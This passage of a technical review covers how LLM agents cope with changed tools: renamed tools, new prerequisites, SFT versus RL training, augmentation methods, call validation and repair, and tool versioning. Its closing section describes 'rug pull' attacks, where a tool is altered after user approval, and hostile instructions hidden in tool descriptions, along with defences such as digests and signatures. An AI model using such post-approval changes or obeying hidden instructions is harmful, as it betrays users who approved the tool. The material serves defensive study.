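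These designs also differed in how many calls a request needed. Securing a house for the night took eight calls with the most fine-grained tools, three with the four-tool set, and five with the sets of one or two tools. The four-tool set therefore included shortcuts like the sandbox's, and its advantage may come as much from shorter plans as from a shorter list of tools.

### Training on one arrangement and testing on another

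These comparisons show how hard each design is to use, but they don't test drift, because the models had no special training on the original tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues came closer to testing drift when they trained Qwen3-4B on the original tools alone and tested it on the rewritten ones. The figures below are success rates, and those for trained models average three runs.

| Tools at test | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
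|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 79% | 82% |
| Split by listed values | 76% | 81% | 82% |
| Split by numeric range | 76% | 67% | 81% |
| All operations, one bundle per domain | 66% | 40% | 71% |
| Value exchanged for a reference first | 77% | 64% | 83% |
| One action spread over several calls | 28% | 18% | 30% |

SFT made the model slightly better on the tools it had trained on and much worse on several others. RL did not make it worse on any. The sandbox's reversal test showed a similar contrast for most of SFT's training. Before training, the model could seldom handle an action split across several calls, and neither method taught it to.

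### New prerequisites

In the last two rows of that table, the agent must complete another step before the one it wants. In the milder version, `set_thermostat` no longer accepts "upstairs" as a zone, so the agent must first call a second tool to get a reference, then pass that reference to `set_thermostat`. In the harsher version, setting the thermostat takes five calls: one to open a transaction, one each for zone, mode and temperature, and one to confirm. Every call after the first must include the transaction's identifier, and the thermostat's settings do not change until the agent confirms.

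A third version hid the operations. The agent had to request a list of methods and their fields, then call a general tool named `invoke`. Qwen3-4B succeeded in 7% of tasks. When it failed, it had usually filled in wrong values that didn't trigger an error.

Transactions and hidden methods lowered most older models' scores, often to near zero, while the newer Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored about as well as with the original tools. Liu, Tan and colleagues also tested two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash. Switching between equivalent tool designs changed each model's score by up to 32 points, but both struggled with a long list of operations, not with the extra steps.

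A model that follows a new prerequisite in a quick trial may still fail on real tasks. Qwen3-4B followed the transaction procedure 97% of the time when given single, simple instructions, but it succeeded in only 28% of the real tasks, most of which need several actions. A developer who adds a confirmation step should test it on whole tasks.

An agent may skip a required call even when it is documented. *Beyond Perfect APIs* describes a lamp whose specification requires calling `power_on()` before `color_set()`. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120B consistently left out `power_on()`, and `color_set()` failed.

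### Tools that depend on many others

Real software can have far longer chains of dependent tools. The benchmark *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulates seven applications for tasks such as messaging, shopping and share trading. More than 150 of their tools depend on one another. Before sending a message, an agent may have to speed up the network connection, look up the recipient's user ID, unblock the contact and obtain permission.

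Gemini 3 Flash did best, completing 55% of the 47 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 40% and GPT-5.1 19%, while three people using the same tools and documentation averaged 94%. Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of the required changes, so many of its failed attempts were nearly complete. Because the tools never change during the benchmark, it measures how well models handle dependencies but doesn't test whether they can adapt to new ones.

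One of its results does bear on drift. Many agents see only the tools whose descriptions best match a request, and a prerequisite may not resemble the request at all. For example, nothing in "send a message to Anna" suggests that network acceleration is needed. Gemini 3 Flash's success rate fell from 55% with the full list of tools to 28% with the 60 best matches and 13% with the best 30. It rose only to 37% when the model could search for tools as it worked. If an update adds a prerequisite, an agent that sees only the best matches may never see the new tool.

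Anthropic found the opposite in the internal tests described earlier. Claude was more accurate when it searched for tools than when every definition was loaded. Both results could hold if Anthropic's tasks had fewer hidden prerequisites, or if its search was better than that of Li, Yang and colleagues, who used a small, general-purpose model to match descriptions.

Agents also skipped steps that no tool required. In one shopping task, the cart already held a banana from an earlier session. The agent added the requested items and checked out without inspecting the cart, so it bought the banana too. An agent cannot learn this kind of dependency from error messages, because the checkout call succeeds even when the agent hasn't inspected the cart.

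## Why training leaves agents brittle, and what training on varied tools repairs

In most of the sandbox tests, the RL copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct coped better with changed tools than the SFT copy did. Lv and colleagues explain this with an argument in four steps:

1. SFT rewards a model for predicting the expert's next call.
2. Tools keep the same names throughout training, so the model can predict the name from the request alone.
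3. The model therefore learns to link requests to names and leaves the descriptions unread.
4. RL penalises calls that fail, which forces the model to read the descriptions.

They offer a similar but more tentative explanation for how models react to errors. In the SFT data every tool works, so the model learns to continue regardless of what a tool returns. In RL, ignoring an error lowers the reward.

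The first two steps hold, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that for one type of request, the right tool has its usual name in a share 1 − *r* of the training examples and one of *K* equally common new names in the rest. A model that ignores the tool list cannot get its average loss on the choice of name below

−(1 − r) ln(1 − r) − r ln r + r ln K

If the name never changes, *r* and this minimum are both 0, and the model gains nothing by consulting the list. If 30% of the examples use one of ten new names, the minimum is about 1.3, and the model has to consult the list to get below that.

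The third step is too strong. Fixed names remove the reward for reading descriptions but don't penalise it, so a model may keep reading them. In the PIPE tests, for instance, Qwen3-8B kept most of what SFT had taught it on WebShop even when its actions were called `z1` and `z2`.

### Does reinforcement learning force a model to read?

The fourth step is the weakest. The sandbox's reward counted only accuracy and format, so a failed call lowered the reward only if it spoiled one of those. A model that calls a nonexistent tool, reads the error and then finds the right answer can get as much reward as one that makes no mistake. The tools also kept their names during RL, so a model could still get the full reward by using memorised names.

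The sandbox results suggest that RL at first improved the model's use of descriptions. With random identifiers, the untrained model kept 74–79% of its accuracy, while the RL copy kept 95–101% after 40 steps. In the trap test, where an obsolete tool keeps its familiar name, retained accuracy rose from 65–78% to 82–93% over the same steps, but fell back to 70–80% by step 280. One reading is that the model first learned to match requests to tools, then slowly came to rely on the tools' names because they never changed in training.

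The RL copy handled unfamiliar requests worse than the SFT copy, which suggests that RL did not make the model a more careful reader in general. When Lv and colleagues surrounded each request with irrelevant chatter, the RL copy fell from 91.4% to 61.0%, while the SFT copy fell only from 82.3% to 75.2%. When they rephrased requests in a vaguer or more roundabout way, the RL copy scored 74.8% and the SFT copy 78.3%. These tests changed the user's wording, not the tools, but the results rule out the simple explanation that SFT memorises and RL generalises.

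Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide better support for that story in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In one, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other, it had to follow instructions through city streets, choosing compass directions such as "northeast" in training and turns such as "slightly left" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

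RL and further SFT started from the same model, which had already had some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. In the text version of the street task, the starting model chose the right move under the new rule 80.8% of the time. RL raised this to 91.8%, and further SFT lowered it to 1.3%. Picking at random from the few permitted moves would have done better, so the SFT model was probably still writing compass directions. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, and further SFT lowered it to 3.4%.

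The street task resembles tool drift because it changes the actions the model can take. It is harder than renaming, though, since "left" corresponds to a different compass direction each time the agent turns. RL used only one rule in these experiments, as it did in the sandbox, and still improved performance on the other, so RL can generalise without varied rules. Chu and colleagues also found that RL failed without any SFT, because the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. When RL started from a model with too much SFT, it did not restore performance on the new rule. Developers commonly run SFT before RL, but they can't count on RL to undo habits learned during SFT.

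Another result fits Lv and colleagues' idea that RL teaches a model to use feedback. In the card game, a program checked each answer and let the model revise it. With the same amount of computation, RL improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 percentage points when the model had ten such rounds and by 0.5 points when it had one.

### Staying close to the original model

RL may also leave an agent less brittle because it changes the model less. The original model could already read a tool's description and follow a message that named a replacement tool. If SFT overwrites these skills and RL preserves them, the RL-trained agent will handle drift better than the SFT-trained one, even though RL taught it nothing about drift.

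Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much a model forgets when trained with SFT and with RL. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and programming. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. RL left the older skills almost intact, while SFT weakened them as it improved performance on the new task.

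They explain the difference by where the training examples come from. In RL the model learns from its own attempts, so training mostly makes some of the things it already does more likely. Suppose a request has two correct solutions, and the model finds solution A in 30% of attempts, solution B in 10% and neither in the other 60%. Keeping only the successes gives 75% A and 25% B. An expert who always uses B would instead pull the model to 100% B. The usual measure of how far a new distribution *q* is from an old one *p* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

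KL(q‖p) = Σ q ln(q/p)

The divergence is 0.92 for the first outcome and 2.30 for the second, although both solve the task every time. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, among distributions that always succeed, the one produced by keeping only the successes has the smallest divergence.

Their experiments also bear on the claim that penalizing wrong answers is what reduces forgetting. They compared four methods on the science task, two that learned from the model's own attempts and two that learned from other sources. In each pair, one method also learned from wrong answers. The two that used the model's own attempts forgot less, and learning from wrong answers made little difference. A model trained only on its own correct answers did about as well as one trained with GRPO. SFT could also match RL when its examples came from a model already trained with RL.

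The sandbox partly fits this account. Lv and colleagues used a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT than for RL, and nearly three times as many steps. With their optimiser, each step moves a weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, so SFT could have moved the weights more than 80 times as far as RL did. But they did not measure how much either copy's behaviour changed, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that changes in the weights predict forgetting poorly.

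The account would also explain why the RL copy struggled with padded requests. The untrained model lost more than half its accuracy on those, and a model that stays close to its starting point will tend to keep its weaknesses along with its strengths. The account doesn't explain the early improvement with random identifiers, where the RL copy did better than the untrained model.

Closeness to the original model also doesn't fully explain forgetting. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the KL divergence from the original model accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which also found that RL causes less forgetting, reports a correlation of only 0.52 across its models and datasets, or about 27% of the variation. Both studies measured the loss of older skills without changing any tools after training.

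### Misleading names and failed calls

AgentRobustBench allows a more direct test on tools by applying the 22 kinds of fault described earlier to 199 single-turn tasks. The models Zhou and colleagues test include three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: the original, one trained by SFT on a set of 4,000 tool-use examples, and one trained by RL on such a set. The table gives each version's accuracy on the ordinary tasks and how many percentage points it lost under each group of faults.

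| Version | Ordinary tasks | Reworded text | Duplicate or similar tools | Misleading tool information | Failed first call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60.8% | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| SFT | 59.8% | 1.9 | 18.4 | 44.3 | 57.7 |
| RL | 63.8% | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |

Each loss has a margin of error of about seven points. The misleading-information tests add a rival tool whose name may suggest that it is cheap or fast when it is described as the opposite, so a model has to read the description to choose correctly. RL made no difference, even though its reward in this case depended directly on naming the right tool. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that penalties force a model to read. However, the names mislead through what their words suggest, not through memory of earlier training, so the test does not measure symbolic anchoring itself.

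Part of the loss may also come from the scoring. In one published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil without stating a preference about cost or speed. The model calls `country_info.capital`, but the benchmark counts this as wrong because its designated answer is an added tool, `cou_info.cap`.

SFT and RL differ sharply only in the last column. After a failed first call, the SFT version retried correctly in about 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the RL version and 37% for the untrained model. Like the sandbox, this test shows that SFT can almost eliminate a model's ability to react to an error. RL on this dataset mostly preserved the model's existing ability to recover, as the closeness account predicts, but did not improve it. The RL version was, if anything, slightly worse than the untrained model.

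Results for other models in the comparison suggest that RL can do more when training involves multi-turn interaction. The MUA-RL models, built on Qwen3, trained in conversations with simulated users. After a failed call, they lost 23 points at eight billion parameters and 22 at 32 billion, while the ordinary Qwen3 models of the same sizes lost 29 and 38. LoopTool, another Qwen3-based family trained with RL, lost 30 and 40. Its method centres on correcting the labels in its training data. This is only a correlation, because MUA-RL and LoopTool also differ in their data and much else.

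The 21 models tested ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and included OpenAI's o4-mini. Across all of them, reworded text lowered scores by less than five points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered scores by 10 to 20 points, failed calls by about 30 and misleading information by about 40. Larger models scored higher on the ordinary tasks, but their scores did not consistently drop less. O4-mini's score dropped 33 points with misleading information and 28 after a failed call.

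### Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning

If SFT leaves agents brittle because names never change and tools never fail in the training data, then changing the data should help, even if the training method stays the same. Lv and colleagues test this with Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT). It replaces a share α of the clean trajectories D_clean with altered ones, produced by a set of operations G:

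D_PAFT = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

By default α is 0.3, so 30% of the data is altered, in three ways:

- Renaming: a second model rewrites the names and documentation of tools with synonyms or added noise.
- Unexpected feedback: after a correct call, the tool returns a message that it is obsolete or that a value has changed. The trajectory then continues with a corrected call and the original result.
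- Unsolvable tasks: a tool fails with no alternative, and the trajectory ends with the agent saying that it can't complete the task.

The model still learns by imitation, but the behaviour it imitates now includes reading unfamiliar names, recovering from errors and giving up. ToolEVO earlier used recorded recoveries in a similar way.

The table shows results after 800 steps, with all three alterations together and with each alone. The first three result columns give the percentage of accuracy lost, and the last gives how often the agent correctly said a task was impossible.

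| Altered data | Trap with a familiar name | Message naming a replacement | Test labelled as reversed dependencies | Impossible tasks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary SFT) | 50.4 | 45.3 | 28.0 | 0.2% |
| Renaming only | 14.9 | 34.2 | 10.6 | 2.1% |
| Unexpected feedback only | 30.1 | 3.2 | 27.0 | 1.7% |
| Unsolvable tasks only | 38.9 | 36.5 | 31.7 | 99.2% |
| All three | 4.1 | 5.3 | 9.8 | 99.6% |

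The best evidence for Lv and colleagues' diagnosis is that training on renamed tools cut the loss in the trap from 50.4% to 14.9%. A model could fit the renamed examples perfectly by using the familiar name if it is on the list and reading the descriptions only if it isn't. That shortcut would fail in the trap, where the familiar name is on the list but belongs to a tool that no longer does the job. The model must therefore have learned to read descriptions more generally than the training data required.

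Names don't explain everything, because unexpected feedback also cut the trap loss, to 30.1%, and unsolvable tasks cut it to 38.9%. Some of the feedback examples show an agent abandoning a familiar tool for another, which could weaken the link between a request and a tool's name. It is less clear why unsolvable tasks would help, but perhaps any departure from uniform, always successful trajectories makes a model attend more closely to its prompt.

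A good part of RL's advantage over SFT in this comparison probably came from the experience it provided, not from rewards as such. During RL, the model received error codes whenever it made an invalid call, whereas the SFT data contained none. Once Lv and colleagues added errors and corrections to the SFT data, the loss after a message naming a replacement fell from 45.3% to 3.2%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) supports this interpretation, noting that SFT on another model's outputs can match or beat RL in some settings.

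Saying that a task is impossible appears to be a separate skill from recovering from errors. Practice at error recovery barely changed how often agents said it, while training on examples of giving up raised the rate from almost never to almost always. Lv and colleagues had argued that their RL agent guessed because it was rewarded as if every task had an answer, but they did not test this explanation by adding unsolvable tasks to RL.

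They also tried altering 20% and 40% of the data. The trap loss was 6.9% with 20%, 4.1% with 30% and 5.3% with 40%, and the other tests also favoured 30%. They suggest that the model learns too little from too few altered examples, and that too many dilute the clean ones. But the differences between 30% and 40% are only one to three percent of the model's accuracy, and the paper reports one figure for each setting, so the best share could easily differ in another run.

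### Problems with the published figures

The column labelled as reversed dependencies in the PAFT table almost certainly shows a different test. Ordinary SFT lost 52–83% of its accuracy on reversed tools, depending on the stage of training, but the table gives losses of only 28–40%. The column's figures match the appendix's results for a move to a medical setting.

In the medical test, all 12 tools get new names (`caller_id_lookup` becomes `lookup_facility_by_hotline`, for example) and the requests change to match, but the tools still depend on one another in the same way. If the PAFT results in this column also come from the medical test, it makes sense that training on renamed tools helped a lot and training on errors hardly helped. The results would then provide no evidence that PAFT helps with reversed dependencies. The RL copy kept 96% of its accuracy in the medical setting without any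 altered data, so it may have done better there than PAFT.

The other columns also need careful reading. The 50.4% trap loss is for the adult-price tool alone, the worst of the three for SFT. The 45.3% loss after a message naming a replacement is higher than the appendix's figures for all three tools, which range from 21% to 41%.

After 200 training steps, the table shows a 28.6% gain for PAFT in the trap test. It would be odd if the agent did better with a trap than without one, so the comparison is probably with ordinary SFT on unchanged tools at the same step, which had reached only 65.6%. If so, PAFT scored about 84% in the trap test after 200 steps, 85% after 400, 80% after 600 and 79% after 800. The gain later turns into a loss, mainly because the ordinary model's score on unchanged tools rises to 82.3%, and partly because PAFT itself gets slightly worse.

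Even so, 79% is nearly twice the ordinary SFT copy's 40.8% on the same trap and well above the RL copy's 64.3%. The paper does not report how PAFT performs on unchanged tools, which a developer would want to know before altering 30% of a dataset.

### Randomised tools in reinforcement learning

Zhou and colleagues instead altered the training data for RL. They borrowed the idea from robotics, where engineers train robots in simulations with randomly varied friction, lighting or textures so that the real world looks like one more variation. Their approach, ToolRL-DR, keeps an existing RL method but replaces its clean examples with about 3,900 altered ones. These are split equally among 16 of the benchmark's 22 kinds of fault, leaving out the six in which a call fails. Training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct this way took about nine hours on two workstation graphics cards.

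After RL on clean data, misleading information lowered performance by 45.0 points. The recipe reduced that drop to 33.1 points without measurably hurting performance on the ordinary tasks, and a version that kept half the clean examples reduced it to 36.4. The drop from duplicate or similar tools did not change.

Most of this gain came from training on the same kind of fault. In a separate test with training sets of equal size, Zhou and colleagues left the misleading-information examples out of one set. Accuracy on misleading-information faults was 18.8% after clean RL, 23.0% after training on only the other two groups of faults, and 30.3% after training on all three. Training on the other faults therefore accounted for about four of the 11.5 points gained.

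The recipe also reduced the loss after a failed first call from 31.5 to 23.1 points, although the model had never seen a failed call in training. Zhou and colleagues call this their most surprising finding and attribute it to greater persistence. Across all tests with a failed first call, the model gave up without making another call about 240 times, down from 380, but it made a wrong second call about 460 times, up from 428.

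The untrained model lost 23.7 points, so training on altered data brought the model back to where it had started. That training may have prevented damage from clean RL more than it taught a new skill. Persistence also has limits, even with temporary faults. The version trained on clean data recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout recurred on its retries.

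### Which changes the remedies cover

| Remedy and model | Changes in training | Changes in testing |
|---|---|---|
| PAFT, Qwen2.5-7B | Renamed tools and reworded documentation, corrective messages, impossible tasks | Familiar name on an obsolete tool, message naming a replacement, probably a medical version of the tools, impossible tasks |
| ToolRL-DR, Qwen2.5-3B | Reworded text, duplicate or similar tools, misleading information | The same kinds, plus failed first calls |
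| ToolEVO, Llama 3 8B | One version with new names, parameters and response formats | A second version with changes of the same kinds |

In most of these tests, the agent met new examples of a kind of change it had practised. The trap is the clearest exception. None of the tests includes a familiar tool that does the same job but calculates differently, for example by applying a new discount, and none includes a change that the documentation conceals.

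The larger gap is structural reconfiguration. Reversed dependencies did more damage to the RL copy than any other change of tools in the sandbox, and no remedy has shown a clear result on them. They are also harder to add to SFT data than renames. A developer can rename a tool in a recorded trajectory by replacing a string, and the trajectory remains correct. If the order of dependencies changes, the old trajectory no longer works and someone has to produce a new one. In RL the model generates its own trajectories, so the developer would need to change only the tools, their descriptions and any questions that can no longer be answered.

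## Checking calls, repairing them and versioning tools

Developers who build agents on a commercial model often can't retrain it, but they can check each call before running it and have the model correct the ones that fail. Tool providers can also make changes easier to detect.

### SchemaShield-Lite

*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* introduces a method of checking and repair called SchemaShield-Lite, which has three steps:

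1. A validator compares the model's call with the current tool list and schema. It checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments. Calls that pass go ahead unchanged.
2. If a call names no tool, the model chooses again from the tools on the list.
3. The model gets one attempt to repair the call. Its prompt contains the task, the invalid call, the errors that the validator found, and a card that restates the tool's name, description, required fields and types. Where possible, the software forces the model to use the tool it has already chosen.

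Suppose a developer renames the `tel` parameter of `caller_id_lookup` to `phone`, and the agent still sends `tel`. The validator reports that the required field `phone` is missing, and the model can move the number to the new field.

The paper tested this mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, with the reworded descriptions, renamed parameters and added tools described earlier. Repair raised accuracy on the changed tools from 71.7% to 81.3% on 300 DICE-BENCH dialogues and from 58.0% to 80.5% on 200 BFCL tasks. It broke none of the calls that were already right.

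A second attempt alone would have achieved little, as separate runs with the same model show:

| After the first call | DICE-BENCH | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| No second attempt | 71.3% | 59.0% |
| Same prompt again | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Told that the call was invalid and given the tools' names | 75.3% | 62.5% |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 81.3% | 79.5% |

Some of the improvement from repair is unrelated to drift. In the main runs, repair added 29 correct answers on DICE-BENCH and 45 on BFCL, but the model had also failed 10 of those DICE-BENCH tasks and 12 of those BFCL tasks with the original tools. Repair fixed 19 of the 22 failures caused by the tool changes on DICE-BENCH and 33 of the 45 on BFCL.

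The second step matters because Qwen3.5-9B often left out the tool's name. Without that step, accuracy after repair was 78.0% on DICE-BENCH and 72.5% on BFCL.

Repair increased token use by 32.6% on DICE-BENCH and 47.1% on BFCL. On both benchmarks, each additional correct answer took about 3,500 extra tokens, or two to three times as many as an ordinary call uses. In a timed run on BFCL, 27% of calls needed repair. Each repair took 13 seconds on average, adding about 3.5 seconds per task when averaged over all tasks.

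A simpler measure, putting the card in the first prompt and repairing nothing, may do nearly as well on some tasks. Accuracy on the changed BFCL tools was 81.0% with the card in the prompt, compared with 64.0% without it. On DICE-BENCH the card helped less, raising accuracy from about 71% to 77%.

On BFCL, repair helped some models much more than others. It raised Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 63.5% to 84.5%, but Llama-4-Scout only from 63.5% to 66.5%, fixing one of its 11 drift failures. In 43 of the 200 tasks, Llama-4-Scout still hadn't named a usable tool after choosing again. In a separate test on DICE-BENCH, where Llama-4-Scout was given the right tool, repair fixed 12 of its 16 failures. The model therefore seems to have more trouble naming a tool than filling in the call. GPT-4o-mini had lost only five tasks to the changes and gained four from repair, too few to rule out chance.

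No tool was renamed in these tests, so the results don't show how well repair would work for an agent that keeps calling a tool by its old name.

### What a validator can see

Let [S] be the set of calls that a schema S accepts. If an update replaces S with S′, a validator stops an old call *c* only when

c ∉ [S′]

In a semantic conflict, the old call is still in [S′], so the validator accepts it. The table applies this test to changes in the sandbox's tools.

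| Change | An old call |
|---|---|
| `caller_id_lookup` gets a new name | Fails, because the old name is not on the list |
| A required field gets a new name | Fails, because the new field is missing |
| An optional field gets a new name | Fails only if the schema forbids fields it does not declare |
| `get_adult_cost_by_name` applies a new discount, stated in its description | Passes |
| `get_adult_cost_by_name` starts returning cents without notice | Passes |
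| Another tool must run first and supply a required value | Fails if the value is missing |
| Another tool must run first but supplies no value | Passes |

The validator flagged all 45 of Qwen3.5-9B's drift failures on BFCL and 20 of the 22 on DICE-BENCH. The shares were this high because the changes tested never altered what a tool does. By contrast, a validator would have passed every well-formed call to the obsolete tools in the Beijing sandbox's trap test.

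Stricter schemas can also replace invalid calls with valid but useless ones. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, gave a model the same tool documentation either as prose or as formal schemas. Schemas reduced the average number of invalid calls per run from 5.39 to 3.72, but valid calls that did not advance the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. Runs were limited to seven steps on average, so the model wasted most of its steps with either format. Detailed error reports did not change these counts. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was very small and completed none of the eight tasks under any condition, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that can do the work.

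Checking calls also has limited value for larger models, but for a different reason. In the MCPEvol-Bench tests, Liu and colleagues had an LLM update real servers in five rounds while keeping them compatible with old calls. A second LLM graded each agent's work out of ten. GPT-5.4's average fell from 7.23 to 6.24, Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 7.22 to 6.18 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 7.15 to 6.77. Across these three models, planning errors and misread results each rose by about a third, but schema violations and wrong choices of tool did not rise significantly, so a validator would have caught few of the added errors.

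Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with extra components on the updated servers. A memory module raised its score to 6.71, and a reflection step raised it to 6.60. They did not report the effect of these components on the original servers, so the gains may not be specific to drift.

### New names for new behaviour

When a tool's behaviour changes, the provider can give the new version a new name so that a validator can detect the change. An agent that calls the old version after it has been withdrawn then gets an error instead of a plausible but wrong result. The Model Context Protocol's definition of a tool lists no version field, but one of its examples of a valid name is `DATA_EXPORT_v2`.

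This replaces a semantic conflict with a renaming, which may itself confuse an agent. The sandbox results suggest the exchange is worthwhile, because the SFT copy coped much better when a tool was only renamed than when the old name also stayed on the list but no longer did its old job.

GitLab has adopted a form of versioning for its MCP tools. *Introduce MCP tool versioning* describes the aim as releasing and withdrawing tools safely, and *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* plans support for the current and previous versions. Neither document measures the effect on agents.

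An agent that sees two versions of a tool can choose the wrong one, as happened with similar tools in the Mem2ActBench tests. A provider could avoid this by listing only the new version while still accepting calls to the old one. However, a validator that checks tool names against the list would then block calls to the old version, even though they still work.

How a server reports a withdrawn tool name affects whether the model can correct its call. The protocol treats a call to an unknown tool as a protocol error, which the client (the software that connects the agent to the server) may or may not show to the model. It treats an invalid value as an execution error, which the client should show so that the model can correct itself. A provider could therefore keep the old name for a while and have it return an execution error that names the replacement. The sandbox's RL copy lost almost no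 accuracy when it received such messages, but the SFT copy lost much more.

Providers do not have to give such warnings. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists a minimum twelve-month deprecation period among the changes in its July revision, but this covers features of the protocol, not the tools that servers offer.

### Notices of a changed list

A server's notice that its tool list has changed gives no details, so a client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one.

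Clients can store a server's tool list to avoid fetching it repeatedly. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to state how long a client may treat the list as fresh, but a server may still change its tools sooner. If a list is marked fresh for five minutes and the server changes a tool after one minute without sending a notice, the client may use the old definition for four more minutes. A notice makes the stored list stale immediately, and a client may also fetch a new list when a call fails unexpectedly.

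Client software does not always act on notices. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested the protocol's official TypeScript and Python libraries and found that both passed on a notice only if the developer had written code to receive it.

An agent may also fail to adapt after receiving a new tool list. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, agents with outdated experience often failed even when the prompt contained the new definition. A notice also does not help when a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same, because the client fetches the same text again.

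### Tests with known answers

A contract test can detect a change in a tool's behavior even when its name, schema and description stay the same. The test sends a request whose correct answer is known and checks the reply. Suppose the full price of an adult ticket is 188 and `get_adult_cost_by_name` should return half of it, so the test expects 94. If the provider changes the factor from 0.5 to 0.1, the tool returns 18.8 and the test fails.

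The protocol also lets a provider publish a schema for a tool's results, but checking results against it would not catch this error, because 94, 18.8 and a price in cents are all numbers. A field named `price_usd` would help with units, since a switch to cents would require a new name, which a validator could detect.

Chen and colleagues built a test of this kind in ProbeID. It calls a tool twice to record reference replies and measure how much they normally vary, then accepts or refuses the current tool depending on how far its replies differ from those. In one trial it refused three of seven changes. Three of the four it accepted had only one recorded request, which made the permitted difference larger than any the test could measure. A provider therefore needs several known requests for each tool. Across 16 benchmark tasks, verification reduced corrupted calls in four test conditions.

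Such tests also raise false alarms. After 69 days, ten tools appeared to have changed, but Chen and colleagues excluded three because their own test software or computer had caused the difference. Three of the remaining seven were the weather tools, whose answers are supposed to change. Tests of such tools have to check something more stable, such as the unit or whether the value falls in a plausible range. The recorded server versions never changed during the study, so comparing version numbers would not have revealed any of the seven changes.

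Testing is harder for tools that make payments or delete files, because each test has real effects unless the provider offers a practice environment.

### Rewritten descriptions

Sometimes a tool's definition is accurate but too vague for an agent to use well. Guo and colleagues trained a model to write better descriptions using only the existing definition, so a provider could run it after every update. They first trained it with summaries of successful and failed calls, then gradually withheld these so that it learned to infer useful details without them.

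One example is a tool that scores how walkable an address is. Its original description was just "Get Walk Score", and the explanation of one field came from an unrelated film service. The rewritten version gave the valid ranges for latitude and longitude, corrected that field's explanation and listed uses to avoid.

The benefit depends on the task. For GPT-4.1, new descriptions raised the success rate from 49.5% to 74.9% on a set of film tools and from 34.9% to 49.3% on a set of music tools. On single-step requests outside these sets, the rate rose only from 59.2% to 60.7%, and a simpler method that prompts a model with general guidelines reached 61.6%.

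Guo and colleagues did not test tools that had changed. They warn that the rewriter may invent limits that the server doesn't enforce, but did not measure how often this happens. If a tool's behaviour changes but its definition stays the same, the rewriter gets the same input and has no basis for a correction.

A better description can also draw calls away from other tools. In *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a server whose descriptions met the study's standards was chosen 72% of the time over others that did the same job, compared with 20% expected by chance.

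### Tools altered after approval

Many agents ask the user to approve a tool before its first use. A dishonest provider can offer a harmless tool, wait for approval and then change what it does. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) calls this a rug pull. It works because client software often stores the approval under the tool's name and doesn't check the definition again. An agent that chooses a tool by a memorised name makes a similar mistake, but a better model would not fix this one because the flaw is in the client software.

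One defence is for the client to store a digest of a tool's definition, a short fingerprint computed from its text, when the user approves the tool. If the digest changes, the client blocks the tool or asks the user to approve it again. The client has to keep its own record because, as Kraishan found, the protocol's public registry holds no tool definitions. *ADR-004* (2026), from the outside software project MCP Hangar, describes a proposal to make servers publish a digest for every tool. The proposal was still open in May, and the July specification lists no digest field.

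Another defence is a digital signature, which shows who published a tool definition and that nobody has altered it since. Bhatt and colleagues propose signing definitions, numbering their versions and asking for approval again at each new version. A signature protects against impostors but not against the provider, who can also sign a harmful version.

Asking users to approve tools again covers that case only if they read the requests, and the number of requests depends on the rule for when to send them. Ameur and colleagues compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 public servers, published over 21 months. The table counts requests for tools that users would already have approved.

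| The client asks again when | Requests | Changes that pass without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the definition changes | 2,004 | Behaviour alone |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | Behaviour or description |
| Some old calls may stop working | 617 | Behaviour, description, or new options that leave old calls valid |
| The tool may accept something new | 645 | Behaviour, description, or tighter limits on input |

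The third rule is the usual software test for compatibility. It requires [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that every call the old schema accepted is still valid. Ameur and colleagues' own rule, in the last row, is roughly the reverse, [S′] ⊆ [S], so the new schema accepts only calls the old one accepted. It also accounts for default values, because changing a field's default can change the effect of a call that omits the field.

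An update can keep every old call valid while giving the agent more power. For example, a tool called `execute_command` gained a field that lets the agent choose which program interprets its commands. A safety rule written for one interpreter may not work for another. Of 580 compatible changes, 412 made a tool accept something new. At least 76 of these gave the agent more control over what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

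Their rule would not trigger a request if a provider changed a tool's discount and stated the new one in its description, because the schema would stay the same. It also would not detect hostile instructions hidden in a description. A client could cover both cases by requesting approval whenever any part of the definition changed, but this would triple the number of requests. Ameur and colleagues concede that even 645 requests could lead users to approve without reading. No rule in the table detects a change in a tool's behaviour if its definition stays the same.

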